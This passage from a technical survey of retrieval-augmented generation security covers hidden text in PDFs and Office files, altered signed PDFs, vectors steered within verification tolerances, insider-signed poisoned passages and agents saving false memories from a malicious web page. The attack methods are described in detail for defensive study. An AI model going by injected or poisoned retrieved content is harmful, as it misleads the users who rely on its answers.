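One defence is to turn each page into an image and have a model read the image. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 PDF attack methods in files of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, apparently because the service had switched from reading images to extracting text. Liu and Ming suggest cost as a likely reason for the switch, and the service doesn't notify users when it happens.

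Li's defence, Prism, uses an Office file's display rules to work out what a person would see, and uses images only where the rules leave this unclear. It recovered the correct text for all five attacks and for 28 further test files. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, a false-positive rate of 2.6%. The rule-based part takes about half a millisecond per document, but reading images takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it. Text half a point high got past the rule-based part. Li made both Prism and the test files.

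False alarms also vary with the corpus. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner for suspicious structures in PDFs. Its font rule flagged 0.24% of ordinary PDFs from the web but 6.8% of academic papers, because common typesetting software leaves out the table that links character codes to letters. They inspected 30 of these flagged files and found no attacks. A threshold tuned on web files would have created a lot of unnecessary work at a university library.

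### Signed PDFs that change after signing

PDFs can carry their own digital signatures, but a valid signature does not guarantee that the reader sees what the signer saw. The format allows people to add comments or further signatures to a signed file. Software appends these to the end without changing the signed bytes, so the original signature remains valid. The PDF viewer then has to check whether the additions are harmless.

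*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) shows that an attacker can change what a signed PDF displays without invalidating the signature. In one version, the attacker prepares a contract with harmful text hidden behind an image. The signer sees only the image and signs. The attacker then appends an update that removes the image, and the next reader sees the harmful text with a valid signature. In other versions, the attacker replaces visible content. The attacks worked in 16 of 29 PDF viewers, including Adobe's. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes, but many other companies did not respond to the researchers, according to Security Affairs' *Shadow attacks allow replacing content in signed PDF files*.

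A company can detect the appended update by hashing the whole file, including anything after the signed part, when it approves the file. But the hash does not protect the model from text that was already behind the image. Nine of the ten PDF programs in one of Liu and Ming's tests extracted text from behind an opaque shape. The model could therefore read the harmful clause before the attacker made it visible.

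An older attack changes none of the file's bytes. In *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, Popescu (2012) made a file that was both a valid PDF and a valid TIFF image, with different content in each. The victim signed the PDF, and the attacker then changed the file extension so that it opened as the image. Even a hash of the whole file would match. To prevent this, the attestation should state the file type, and the system should refuse to open the file as anything else.

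### Content Credentials for text and documents

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a broader standard for signed provenance called Content Credentials. It attaches a manifest to a file, a signed record that can state the file's origin and edit history. The manifest contains a hash of the file's bytes and may also contain a fingerprint or watermark that survives moderate changes, as imgkey's *c2pa overview* explains. Trust in the manifest depends on the same kind of certificates that websites and PDF signatures use (C2PA, 2025). According to the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a valid credential shows that the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with, but not whether they are good or bad.

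PDFs can hold a C2PA manifest inside the file. For text, earlier C2PA guidance recommended keeping the manifest in a separate repository, because text files had no place for one. Version 2.4 of the standard now defines three ways to embed it, which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists. The manifest can go in an HTML tag on a web page, in a marked comment block in Markdown or program code, or in invisible Unicode characters in plain text, which survive copying and pasting.

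The plain-text method conflicts with defences against hidden text. If each byte of a 2,000-byte manifest becomes one invisible character, a 3,000-character article grows to 5,000 characters, 40% of them hidden. That is twice RAGShield's limit for blocking. If a loader strips the invisible characters, it deletes the manifest. The system therefore has to read and check the manifest before removing it and looking for other hidden text.

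Many files have no credential. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most of the certificates people exchange as PDFs are unsigned.

### What to sign

A company can sign the original file, the extracted text or each chunk, and each choice leaves a gap.

| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The signer approved these bytes | An extractor that returns something different |
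| Extracted text | The signer approved this wording | Whether the text came from the claimed file |
| Each chunk | The signer approved this passage | Missing context, such as an exception in the next chunk |

In the refund example, one chunk might contain the rule that the agent can approve refunds of up to $250, and the next might contain the exception for gift cards. Both chunks have valid signatures, but the agent may retrieve only the first.

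The best option is to sign one linked record that covers the file, the extracted text and the chunks. The record should contain the file's hash and type, the extractor's name, version and settings, the canonical form, and the hash of the full text. For each chunk, it should give a hash and the start and end positions in the text. A hash tree can cover the chunks, and the positions let the system fetch neighbouring passages when context matters.

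Two parties usually have to sign. The publisher can sign only the original file, because it doesn't know which extractor each customer will use. The company running the RAG system then signs the record of what it extracted. An auditor can later run the same extractor on the stored file and compare the hashes. Comparing hashes does not work if an AI model transcribed the pages from images, because its wording may vary slightly between runs. In that case, the company has to keep the signed transcription and check it against the pages.

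The misleading budget spreadsheet would still pass a check against the linked record, because the extractor did produce 1,000,000 from the approved file. The signer therefore needs to see the extracted text next to the displayed page, where 1,000,000 would appear beside $1,000.

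## Checking that a stored vector matches its text

A signed record of the file, the extracted text and the chunks leaves out the embedding vectors, which determine what the system retrieves. Suppose the company in the refund example has a second correct and properly signed rule, which allows corporate customers refunds of up to $520. Its vector normally lies near questions about corporate accounts. An attacker who can write to the store moves this vector close to ordinary refund questions and the $250 policy's vector far from them. The agent then reads the corporate rule whenever a private customer asks for a refund. Every text hash still matches because the attacker changed no text.

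The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that the middle of a corpus's vectors is almost empty. Real documents lie far from the centre and from one another, so a vector planted in the middle is closer to many questions than any real document is. When the planted vectors made up about 1% of the corpus and all sat at its centre, they appeared in about 30% of top-ten results. When the researchers divided the corpus into clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each, the figure rose to about 80%, and in the most successful setting the attack worked on 94.4% of queries. (One percent is a lot, though. In a corpus of 100,000 chunks it means 1,000 planted vectors, while PoisonedRAG needed five texts per question.)

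Such vectors can also come from outside the company. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, offer datasets that contain both text and precomputed vectors, and companies often load them without recomputing the vectors. An attacker can upload a modified copy of a popular dataset without needing access to the company's systems.

### VectorPin: signing the vector with its text

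*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and FAISS, and found that none had a built-in check for altered vectors. The paper mainly addresses insiders who smuggle out confidential data by hiding it in vectors, but its proposed defence, VectorPin, also applies to steering. When the embedding model produces a vector, the embedding service signs a short record that ties the vector to its text, and the store keeps that record next to the vector.

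| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | The version of the VectorPin format |
| Source hash | SHA-256 of the text, after NFC normalization |
| Vector hash | SHA-256 of the vector's numbers, written as bytes in a fixed order |
| Number type and count | Whether the numbers have 32 or 64 bits, and how many there are |
| Model | The embedding model's name and, optionally, a hash of its weights |
| Time | When the service signed the record |
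| Extra (optional) | Anything else the signer wants to include, such as a document ID |
| Key ID | Which public key to use for the check |
| Signature | An Ed25519 signature over all the fields except the key ID and the signature itself |

The number type matters because the same value has different bytes in 32 and 64 bits, and so a different hash. The record has no separate field for the signature algorithm. Version 1 always uses Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature, so switching to quantum-resistant signatures would require a new version of the format.

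To check a record, the verifier looks up the key, checks the signature, and compares the hashes with the text and vector it received. It reports each kind of failure separately.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and everything supplied matches |
| Unsupported version | The verifier does not know this version of the format |
| Unknown key | The key is not on the verifier's list |
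| Invalid signature | Someone forged or altered the record |
| Source mismatch | The text differs from the signed text |
| Vector tampered | The vector differs from the signed vector |
| Shape mismatch | The vector has the wrong number of entries |
| Model mismatch | The record names a different model from the one expected |

The distinction is useful because the failures call for different responses. A source mismatch may only mean that an employee updated a document and nobody signed the new version. For a tampered vector, Wanger recommends removing the chunk from search until the company recomputes the vector from the original text.

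The verifier compares only what it receives, so it can return "OK" for an altered vector that it was never given. Wanger suggests that a system could check only the signature at retrieval and leave the full comparison to a later audit. That check would miss an attacker who changes a vector but leaves its old record in place, because the record's signature is still valid. To stop the refund attack at retrieval, the system has to give the verifier the vector as well.

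The full check catches any change to a vector after signing, including small rotations that statistical detectors miss. Wanger is clear about what remains possible:

- Someone with the signing key can sign any vector.
- An attacker who controls the embedding service can have it sign a malicious vector at ingestion.
- If the attacker changes the text before the model reads it, the service computes and signs an honest vector for the false text.
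- An attacker can copy a record, with its text and vector, to another place in the store or to another collection.

The signed time does not prevent rollback either. The format does not require a verifier to reject old records, so an attacker could restore last year's refund policy with its own vector and record. To prevent copying, version 1 lets the signer put a document ID and collection ID in the extra field, but leaves this optional. Wanger expected many developers to get it wrong.

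The current reference software from ThirdKey, Wanger's organization, uses version 2, which is incompatible with version 1. According to its documentation page *Module verifier*, the new verifier can accept IDs that protect against copying and can limit when a key is valid. It accepts version 1 records only if a developer enables this. It still does not protect against a stolen key, a changed source text or a malicious vector signed at ingestion.

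### When the signer chooses the vectors

VectorPin works well for a company that computes its own vectors on a machine it trusts. It helps much less when the vectors come from an outside publisher, who may have chosen them to steer retrieval before signing them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study this case in *Signed but Steerable*. Their attacker is either an insider with a signing key or someone who has taken over the publisher's systems. A reviewer approves all the text, but nobody can tell by looking at a vector's several hundred numbers whether it represents a given passage.

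The obvious check is to run the embedding model on the text again and compare the result with the supplied vector, but even an untampered vector rarely matches exactly. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and because computers round after each step, the order can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

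In *Valori*, Gudur (2025) ran the same model on the same sentences on a Windows PC and a MacBook. The first number of the first vector was −0.06370348 on one and −0.06370351 on the other, and the other four numbers Gudur inspected also differed. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but their hashes would not match.

These differences come from the set-up rather than chance. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that each of three embedding models gave identical vectors in five runs of the same set-up, but different vectors after a switch to a less precise number format. A publisher and its customers rarely have identical set-ups, though, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that even the number of texts processed together could change the result on a single machine.

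Verifiers therefore usually accept a supplied vector if its cosine similarity with the recomputed one is at least some threshold τ, for example 0.999. Even with a threshold this high, an attacker can alter the vector until the similarity drops to τ and still pass the check.

### The margin law

Cosine retrieval ranks documents by their angle to the question, smallest first. Suppose the best document for a question is at 30° and the runner-up is at 32°. The difference, 2°, is the question's margin.

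An attacker wants the runner-up to rank first. The verifier allows the runner-up's vector to turn by at most α = arccos τ, which can bring it at most α closer to the question. The attacker achieves this by turning it straight towards the question, reducing the angle between them from 32° to 32° − α.

| Tolerance | Tolerated angle | Runner-up after the attack | Best document | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
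| 0.999 | 2.56° | 29.44° | 30° | The attacker's choice |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 31.74° | 30° | The right document |

In general, if the best document is at θ₁ and the runner-up at θ₂, the attacker succeeds when θ₂ − α < θ₁. Rearranged, this is

θ₂ − θ₁ < arccos τ

An attacker can hijack a question when its margin is smaller than the tolerated angle, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the margin law. The share of questions exposed at a given tolerance is therefore the share with margins below arccos τ. An attacker who can also turn the best document's vector away from the question gets twice the angle, so in this example a tolerated angle of just over 1° would be enough.

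A tolerance τ of 0.999 allows a surprisingly large angle α because the cosine hardly changes near zero degrees. For small angles, α is about √(2(1 − τ)) radians, so raising τ from 0.999 to 0.99999 makes 1 − τ a hundred times smaller but the angle only ten times smaller.

A company can use the law to choose a tolerance without simulating attacks. Using only its honest vectors and a log of real questions, it computes the margin for each question and counts how many margins are too small.

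### How many questions a tolerance exposes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to a corpus of 950 passages from SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the much smaller MiniLM. In the columns for unknown wording, the attacker knows the target passage and other questions about it, but not how the user will phrase their question.

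| Tolerance | Angle | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

The tolerance in the first row is roughly the rounding difference between two types of processor. The one in the last row comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which many small devices use to run models faster. The researchers computed MiniLM vectors on a Raspberry Pi with 8-bit and ordinary 32-bit numbers, and set the tolerance so that about 99.9% of honestly computed 8-bit vectors would pass. That tolerance leaves 98% to 100% of questions exposed. They measured it only for MiniLM, so the 100% for BGE-M3 assumes the same tolerance.

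The 24.6% for BGE-M3 at 0.999 is a share of the questions for which the right passage originally came first, which were 78% of the answerable ones. That makes it about 19% of all answerable questions. Each question is counted separately. Some change to one vector would hijack each of those counted, but the researchers don't claim that a single altered corpus could hijack them all at once.

Coming first is not always harmful either, because at very small tolerances most of the exposed questions have two nearly identical documents at the top. The worst case was ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, where 23 of 420 questions (5.5%) were exposed to BGE-M3 attacks at the level of rounding differences. In 18 of these, the two documents had the same text, so swapping them would change nothing, which leaves 5 questions (1.2%). Removing duplicates from a corpus would make these estimates more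 useful.

### Compressed vectors

Large vector stores often compress vectors to save memory, which is a second reason for tolerance. 8-bit scalar quantization rounds each number to one of 256 levels, and the 4-bit version rounds it to one of 16. Product quantization compresses further by cutting the vector into short pieces, here of eight numbers each, and storing only the code of the closest match for each piece in a codebook of 256 typical pieces. Binary storage keeps only the sign of each number.

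These formats also limit VectorPin, because its hash covers the exact original numbers. A store that keeps only compressed vectors cannot return those numbers, so records that nobody has tampered with would fail the check. Some stores also keep the original vectors, but the hash does not protect the compressed copies that the search uses.

An auditor can instead decompress a stored vector and compare it with one recomputed from the text. To avoid false alarms, the tolerance must cover the largest error that compression causes in an untampered vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured this error for five corpora and both models, then used the margin law to find the exposure.

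| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit levels | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit levels | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantization | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

They also attacked a product-quantized index built with FAISS, a widely used search library. The corpus held 57,638 documents from FiQA, a financial question-answering dataset. For each of 60 questions, the attacker picked an irrelevant document that originally ranked between 11th and 60th, and replaced its codes with the codebook entries that raised its score most. If the altered vector was too far from the honest one, the attacker undid the least useful changes until it passed.

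All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and 25% of them reached first place. With 60 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 37%. The margin law gave an exposure of 100% for the same index, but the two figures measure different things. Under the law, the closest competitor can turn in any direction. In the FAISS test, the attacker started from documents much further down the list and could use only entries in the codebook. A better search for codes might succeed more often, so 25% is a minimum for this set-up.

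### What steering did to the answers

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran a complete assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5 to test whether altered vectors also make answers worse. The assistant used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, and retrieved three chunks for each of 100 answerable questions. The attacker added one note stating that the requested information was not available in the collection. The note's text stayed the same, and the researchers assumed that a reviewer had approved it. For each question, the attacker gave the note a vector that would bring it into the top three if the tolerance allowed.

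| Check on the note's vector | Note reached the prompt | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system, no attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| 8-bit threshold (0.904) | 94% | 39% | 50% |

Under the 8-bit threshold, correct answers fell by almost half, mostly because the model wrongly refused to answer. The 0.999 tolerance stopped nearly all the damage, even though in the earlier test it left 16.8% of questions exposed with MiniLM and 24.6% with BGE-M3. The note had no particular subject, so the vector computed from its text was far from the questions, and the 2.56° turn that the tolerance allows was not enough to bring it into the top three. In the refund example, the corporate rule is already close to ordinary refund questions, so a small turn might be enough. A tolerance of 0.999 therefore protects well against unrelated notes but poorly against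 documents that resemble the right one.

The size of the drop may differ in other systems. The other two chunks contained the answer, so a larger model might answer correctly despite the note.

### Comparing codes instead of angles

The simplest way to remove the publisher's influence is to discard the supplied vectors and recompute them all. The Raspberry Pi took almost half an hour to do this with BGE-M3, but only 73 seconds with MiniLM, or 42 seconds in 8-bit arithmetic. The MiniLM runs split the corpus into 1,745 shorter passages. For a small corpus, there is often little reason to trust anyone else's vectors.

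The verifier can instead require an exact match, which would detect any change an attacker made to the vector. This works only if the publisher and the verifier can produce identical vectors, and none of the ordinary set-ups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested did so reliably. Gudur's Valori stores vectors in a fixed number format and gives identical search results on different processors, but the embedding model's rounding differences arise before the vectors enter the store.

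For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the codes. The verifier does the following for each chunk:

1. It computes the embedding vector from the text.
2. It compresses this vector with the store's codebook, which it must get from a trusted source.
3. It compares its own codes with the stored ones, entry by entry.
4. Where a code differs, it accepts the neighbouring code only if its own value is so close to the boundary between the two that rounding could explain the difference. Otherwise it rejects the vector.
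5. It overwrites the codes of accepted vectors with its own.

Suppose a store rounds each number to the nearest tenth, so that 0.2 has code 2 and 0.3 has code 3. The boundary between them is 0.25. If the verifier computes 0.2731, it accepts only code 3. If it computes 0.2499999, its own code is 2, but an honest publisher's machine might have computed 0.2500001 and stored 3, so the verifier accepts either code and then writes 2.

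The verifier has to identify these borderline cases from its own calculation. If it relied on the publisher's numbers, an attacker could claim that any value was on a boundary. In genuine borderline cases, an attacker could still choose between two codes, but the last step, overwriting the codes, removes that choice. When the researchers skipped this step, attacks using the choice hijacked no questions with MiniLM and at most 0.16% with BGE-M3.

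A verifier could overwrite every stored vector without comparing it first and get the same search results, but the company would never learn that someone had tampered with the store.

Coarse compression makes this check easier, though it made the tolerance audit useless. A tolerance audit has to allow for the whole compression error, but a code comparison applies the same compression to both sides and has to allow only for rounding differences. These are around a ten-millionth, far smaller than the steps between codes, so few values fall close enough to a boundary for rounding to change their code. With 8-bit levels, between 91% and 99% of honest vectors matched in every entry, depending mainly on the model. With product quantization, at least 99.995% did.

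The method caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS test. It also accepted every honest vector on a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. But the researchers chose the width of the borderline zone using those same vectors, so new documents or a different processor could cause some false alarms. A company should measure the rounding differences between its own machines before using the method.

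Most of the extra work is running the embedding model again. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight chunks per second slowed the language model's writing by 23% to 31% and more than doubled the longest pauses between words. At that rate, checking all 1,745 passages would take less than four minutes, so the device could do it before anyone asks a question. Larger machines can recompute vectors quickly. The Apple laptop computed MiniLM vectors for all 57,638 FiQA documents in under two minutes on its graphics processor.

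### The search index

A search can return the wrong results even if every vector is correct. Many large stores use a graph called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours so that a search doesn't have to compare the question with every vector. The search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors closer to the question. If an attacker removes the links to the $250 refund policy, the search may never reach it, even though its text and vector are genuine. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested only indexes without such a graph, and their method does not check the links.

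Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a provider followed the links correctly. *Atlas* (2026) produces a proof for an HNSW search in 0.8 seconds on a standard test set of a million vectors, and the customer can check it in 40 milliseconds. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of index and produces a proof only when a customer asks for one. In both, the provider first commits to a fixed index, and the proof shows that the search result came from that index. A provider that committed to an index with altered vectors or missing links could still produce valid proofs, so someone has to check the index before the provider commits to it.

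## Signed but false: insiders, unsigned documents and trusted sources

Together, signatures, hash trees and vector checks can ensure that a system reads only what a trusted person or organization approved. If they worked perfectly, the system might not need to judge a document's content at all. That argument rests on four premises:

1. Attackers cannot produce valid signatures.
2. Every document in the corpus has a signature.
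3. The people who sign are honest and competent.
4. The signature covers what the model uses.

The best argument for relying on signatures is that a signature is either valid or invalid, so nobody has to choose a threshold and an attacker gains nothing by rewording a document. In the first version of RAGShield (April 2026), Patil contrasts this with inspecting content, where attackers can study each new detector and write text that evades it. Xu and colleagues also recommend defences based on provenance, or on how documents affect answers, over those that look for abnormal text.

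*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows that content inspection can miss plain false statements. Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents, screens everything an agent writes to it. The screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Karunanidhi then stored 360 plain false statements. In one, the assistant tells a user with 20 Spotify playlists that there are 15. The screen stopped none of the 360, because detecting them would have required already having the correct facts.

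Hidden text and mismatched vectors violate the last premise, but signing the extracted text and recomputing the vectors mostly fixes this. The other three premises are harder to secure.

### Signers who lie or make mistakes

RAGShield's first version checks each document's attestation at ingestion. Used alone, this check stopped every attack by outsiders, but insiders with valid credentials succeeded in 8% to 11% of cases. Attacks that edited existing documents in place reached a 17.5% success rate.

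The result for outsiders follows from the design, since a document without a valid signature cannot get in. The insider rates are rough, because Patil used only 63 attack documents and 500 passages, and simulated the signatures with HMAC. A later version of the paper uses real signatures and gives a short proof that they cannot stop an insider. An insider can change a figure and sign the document with a genuine key, and the check will accept it. Signatures therefore don't change an insider's success rate, and the low insider rates probably reflect how weak these attacks were.

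Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how a poisoned update with a genuine signature affects answers. They chose 30 questions that their small assistant had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five passages that repeated the question and stated a false answer. After the update, the assistant answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, refused to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. The attack was large relative to the corpus, adding 150 passages to only 950.

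Checks on the finished answers barely helped. One used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. It gave the planted answers an average support probability of 92%, because the attacker had written the passages to support them. This kind of check can't reveal that the passages themselves are false. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to establish that the content is trustworthy before signing it.

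An honest signer can cause the same damage by approving a long manual without noticing one wrong dosage. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a lone insider to change a document, but several reviewers can miss the same error.

### Documents without signatures

Most government documents have no signing infrastructure yet, as Patil acknowledges, so an agency that blocked everything unsigned would have little left to retrieve. RAGShield's first version gives a bound for a corpus in which only a share *s* of the documents is signed:

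attack success rate with signatures ≤ (1 − *s*) × attack success rate without them

If 80% of the corpus is signed and attacks would otherwise succeed 97% of the time, as PoisonedRAG did on Natural Questions, the bound on their success rate is 0.2 × 97% = 19.4%. If every document is signed, the bound is zero for attackers who cannot sign.

The 19.4% is too optimistic for most systems, because the share of documents that are unsigned doesn't determine the share of attacks that succeed. PoisonedRAG needed only five texts among 2.7 million passages. If 20% of that corpus were unsigned, an attacker could put all five texts among more than 500,000 unsigned passages. If the search treated signed and unsigned passages alike, the attack would work about as well as before. The bound holds if unsigned documents can influence at most 20% of the questions, for example because the system consults them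 only on subjects that no signed document covers.

For an agent that browses the open web, *s* is close to zero, and even the optimistic bound promises almost nothing.

### Ranking documents by trust

A system that has to accept unsigned documents can still give them less weight. RAGShield's first version sorts sources into five trust tiers and takes the tier into account when it ranks documents. It also has a rule for combined text, which is that a mixture is only as trusted as its worst part:

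trust(A + B) = the lower of trust(A) and trust(B)

An answer that draws on both a signed tax table and an anonymous forum post gets the trust level of the post. This stops an attacker from making a false claim look official by surrounding it with official text. But one weak source also lowers the rating of an otherwise sound answer, and if most answers include such a source, the rating stops being informative.

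Trust-weighted ranking is difficult to tune, as Karunanidhi found with Aegis. Each memory gets a trust value for the channel it came through, such as 0 for web pages and other untrusted input and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Aegis adds this to the similarity score:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + smaller terms

Here *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are weights that the developer chooses. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from a conversation when its lead in similarity is greater than

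0.7 × *w*ₜ ÷ *w*ₛ

With Aegis's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a false statement needs a similarity lead of 0.175 to rank first. Karunanidhi's false statements had a lead of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions, so the trust term made almost no difference. With weights of 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, the required lead rises to 0.544, and the false statements rarely ranked first.

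Karunanidhi tested both settings on 120 questions about long chat histories. Without poison, the system answered 85% of them correctly. The table gives the share of correct answers in three other situations.

| Stored memories | Trust ignored | Default weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison is untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Poison and about a fifth of the harmless memories are untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
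| No poison, but the correct evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The 70% figure is overly favorable because none of the harmless memories marked as untrusted contained an answer, so hiding them removed distractions as well as poison. When the correct evidence came through an untrusted channel, the higher weight hid it for all 120 questions. An attacker could therefore suppress true information by getting the system to label its source as untrusted.

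Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in this setting, because the lead an attacker can gain is about as large as the normal differences between memories. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, such as allowing at most two of every five retrieved passages to come from untrusted sources. This would limit the poison without excluding the only available evidence, but Karunanidhi has not built or tested it.

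Trust tiers also do nothing about an insider at a top-tier source. To catch one, the system has to examine what the document states.

### Why similarity cannot reveal a changed number

RAGShield's first version tried to catch insiders by looking for contradictions between documents. It treated two documents as possibly contradictory if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was between 0.55 and 0.92. The idea is reasonable, since texts below 0.55 are probably about different subjects and texts above 0.92 are nearly the same.

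But a small, harmful edit leaves a passage nearly unchanged. In the later version, Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, and the similarity between the original and altered passages was 0.9998. The contradiction check would have let this edit through because the similarity was far above 0.92. It would also have let through all 174 edits that Patil tested with two embedding models, since the lowest similarity was about 0.976. If an attacker had rewritten the whole passage, the similarity would have been more likely to fall within the band.

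Patil's explanation starts from the way many embedding models work. They compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and average them. If a passage has *n* tokens and the changed number takes up *t* of them, then

change in the passage's vector ≤ (*t* ÷ *n*) × *B*

where *B* is the largest change in any one token's vector. In a passage of 200 tokens with a two-token number, the passage's vector moves by at most 1% of *B*. *B* also does not grow with the size of the numerical change, because the model treats "15" and "65" as two different tokens and not as quantities.

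The proof is not strict, because in most current embedding models a changed number also slightly alters the vectors of the words around it. The measurements are better evidence. Edits that changed a figure by less than 1% and edits that more than doubled it both had an average similarity of 0.9989. Making the check more sensitive would not help much, since a rule that also flagged every pair above 0.99 would flag harmless copies and routine corrections.

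### Comparing figures across sources

The later version of RAGShield compares the numbers themselves. It keeps the signature check to block outsiders, then extracts each figure from a document as a record with four parts. For example, "the standard deduction for single filers is $15,500" becomes:

- Subject: standard deduction
- Qualifier: single filer
- Value: 15,500
- Unit: US dollars

The program does this with 120 text patterns for subjects and 16 for qualifiers. Tax documents often leave out the subject, as in "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly", so the program takes it from a nearby sentence. This raised the share of figures it could link to a subject from 87.1% to 98.5%, and adding more patterns raised it to 99.8%.

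RAGShield then looks up what other sources give for the same item.

| Figures from other sources | Result |
|---|---|
| Two or more, with over 80% in agreement | Verified |
| Two or more, with some agreement but not over 80% | Disputed |
| Two or more, with none in agreement | Suspicious |
| One, which disagrees | Suspicious |
| One, which agrees, or none at all | Unverified |

If a passage gives the deduction as $15,500 but three other sources give $15,000, RAGShield labels the passage "suspicious" because no other source agrees with it. RAGShield replaces a disputed or suspicious passage with one from the most trusted source that has the agreed figure. The whole check takes about 8 milliseconds per question.

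Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications by the US tax authority, the IRS. The attacks altered each of 86 figures in five ways, by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or by cutting it about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. RAGShield caught all 430 alterations, while a check based only on embeddings missed 351.

These conditions were favourable because Patil chose 86 figures that each appeared in at least two places, leaving out the other 113 (57%) of the corpus's 199 distinct figures. If an insider changes a figure that appears only once, the result is "unverified" and the passage gets through. Some of the "sources" were also different sections of the same publication, and an insider who can edit one section can probably edit the other. If most sources for a figure are false, the comparison favours the false value.

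An adaptive attacker can also write the number in a form that the patterns miss. Of 139 attempts using seven such tricks, 43 got through. All 43 used spelled-out numbers, abbreviations such as "$15.5K", or percentages such as "103.3%" of last year's amount. Patil argues that these forms also make the false figure harder for the language model to use. That may have been true of the small 1.1-billion-parameter model in the tests, but current models read "$15.5K" without difficulty.

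RAGShield's false alarm rate is also uncertain. It flagged none of 100 harmless passages, but these came from Wikipedia and contained no figures of the kind it checks. Legitimate changes are harder to handle, because the first document with next year's deduction contradicts every older one. RAGShield therefore expects the IRS to announce new amounts in October or November and flags changes at other times. But in July 2025, Congress raised that year's deduction for single filers from $15,000 to $15,750, and RAGShield would have flagged the correct new figure. The calendar check also misses a false figure that an insider introduces in November.

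Comparing figures is still the most promising of these content checks for prices, dosages and legal limits, because these often appear in several official documents. It cannot catch a false statement that contains no number.

### A contradiction screen that preferred the attacks

A more general approach is to use a language model to check whether a new statement contradicts existing ones. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried this in *Signed but Steerable* with a small model trained for natural language inference, which means classifying whether one text supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. The system would hold back an addition if the model's estimated probability of a contradiction was 50% or more.

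The screen had an AUROC of 0.18 for changes that silently replaced a fact, so it usually rated them as less contradictory than harmless changes. The model treated shared words as agreement, so it rated a near-copy with one altered fact as supporting the original.

Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.82, but the reversed score would mainly measure how closely one text copies another. In an unplanned analysis, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured near-copying more directly and reached an AUROC of 0.998. An attacker can defeat this measure by paraphrasing the whole passage. Honest corrections are also often near-copies with one changed fact, so the measure would send many of them for review.

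A current large model would probably detect the conflict between refund limits of $250 and $520 if given both sentences together. But the system would still have to find that pair among thousands of documents, and the attacker could add a plausible explanation, such as an annual adjustment. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore treat such screening as secondary and consider it more reliable to require several editors' signatures.

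### Agents that sign their own false memories

All these checks assume that documents and their signers are separate from the system that reads them, but an agent with a memory both reads and writes documents. Suppose a customer's email links to a page that falsely states that the company now refunds up to $520. The agent reads the page and saves the note "Refund limit is $520." A week later, while talking to another customer, it retrieves the note, even though the attacker never had access to its memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys several studies in which untrusted pages and documents entered an agent's memory this way and influenced its later behaviour.

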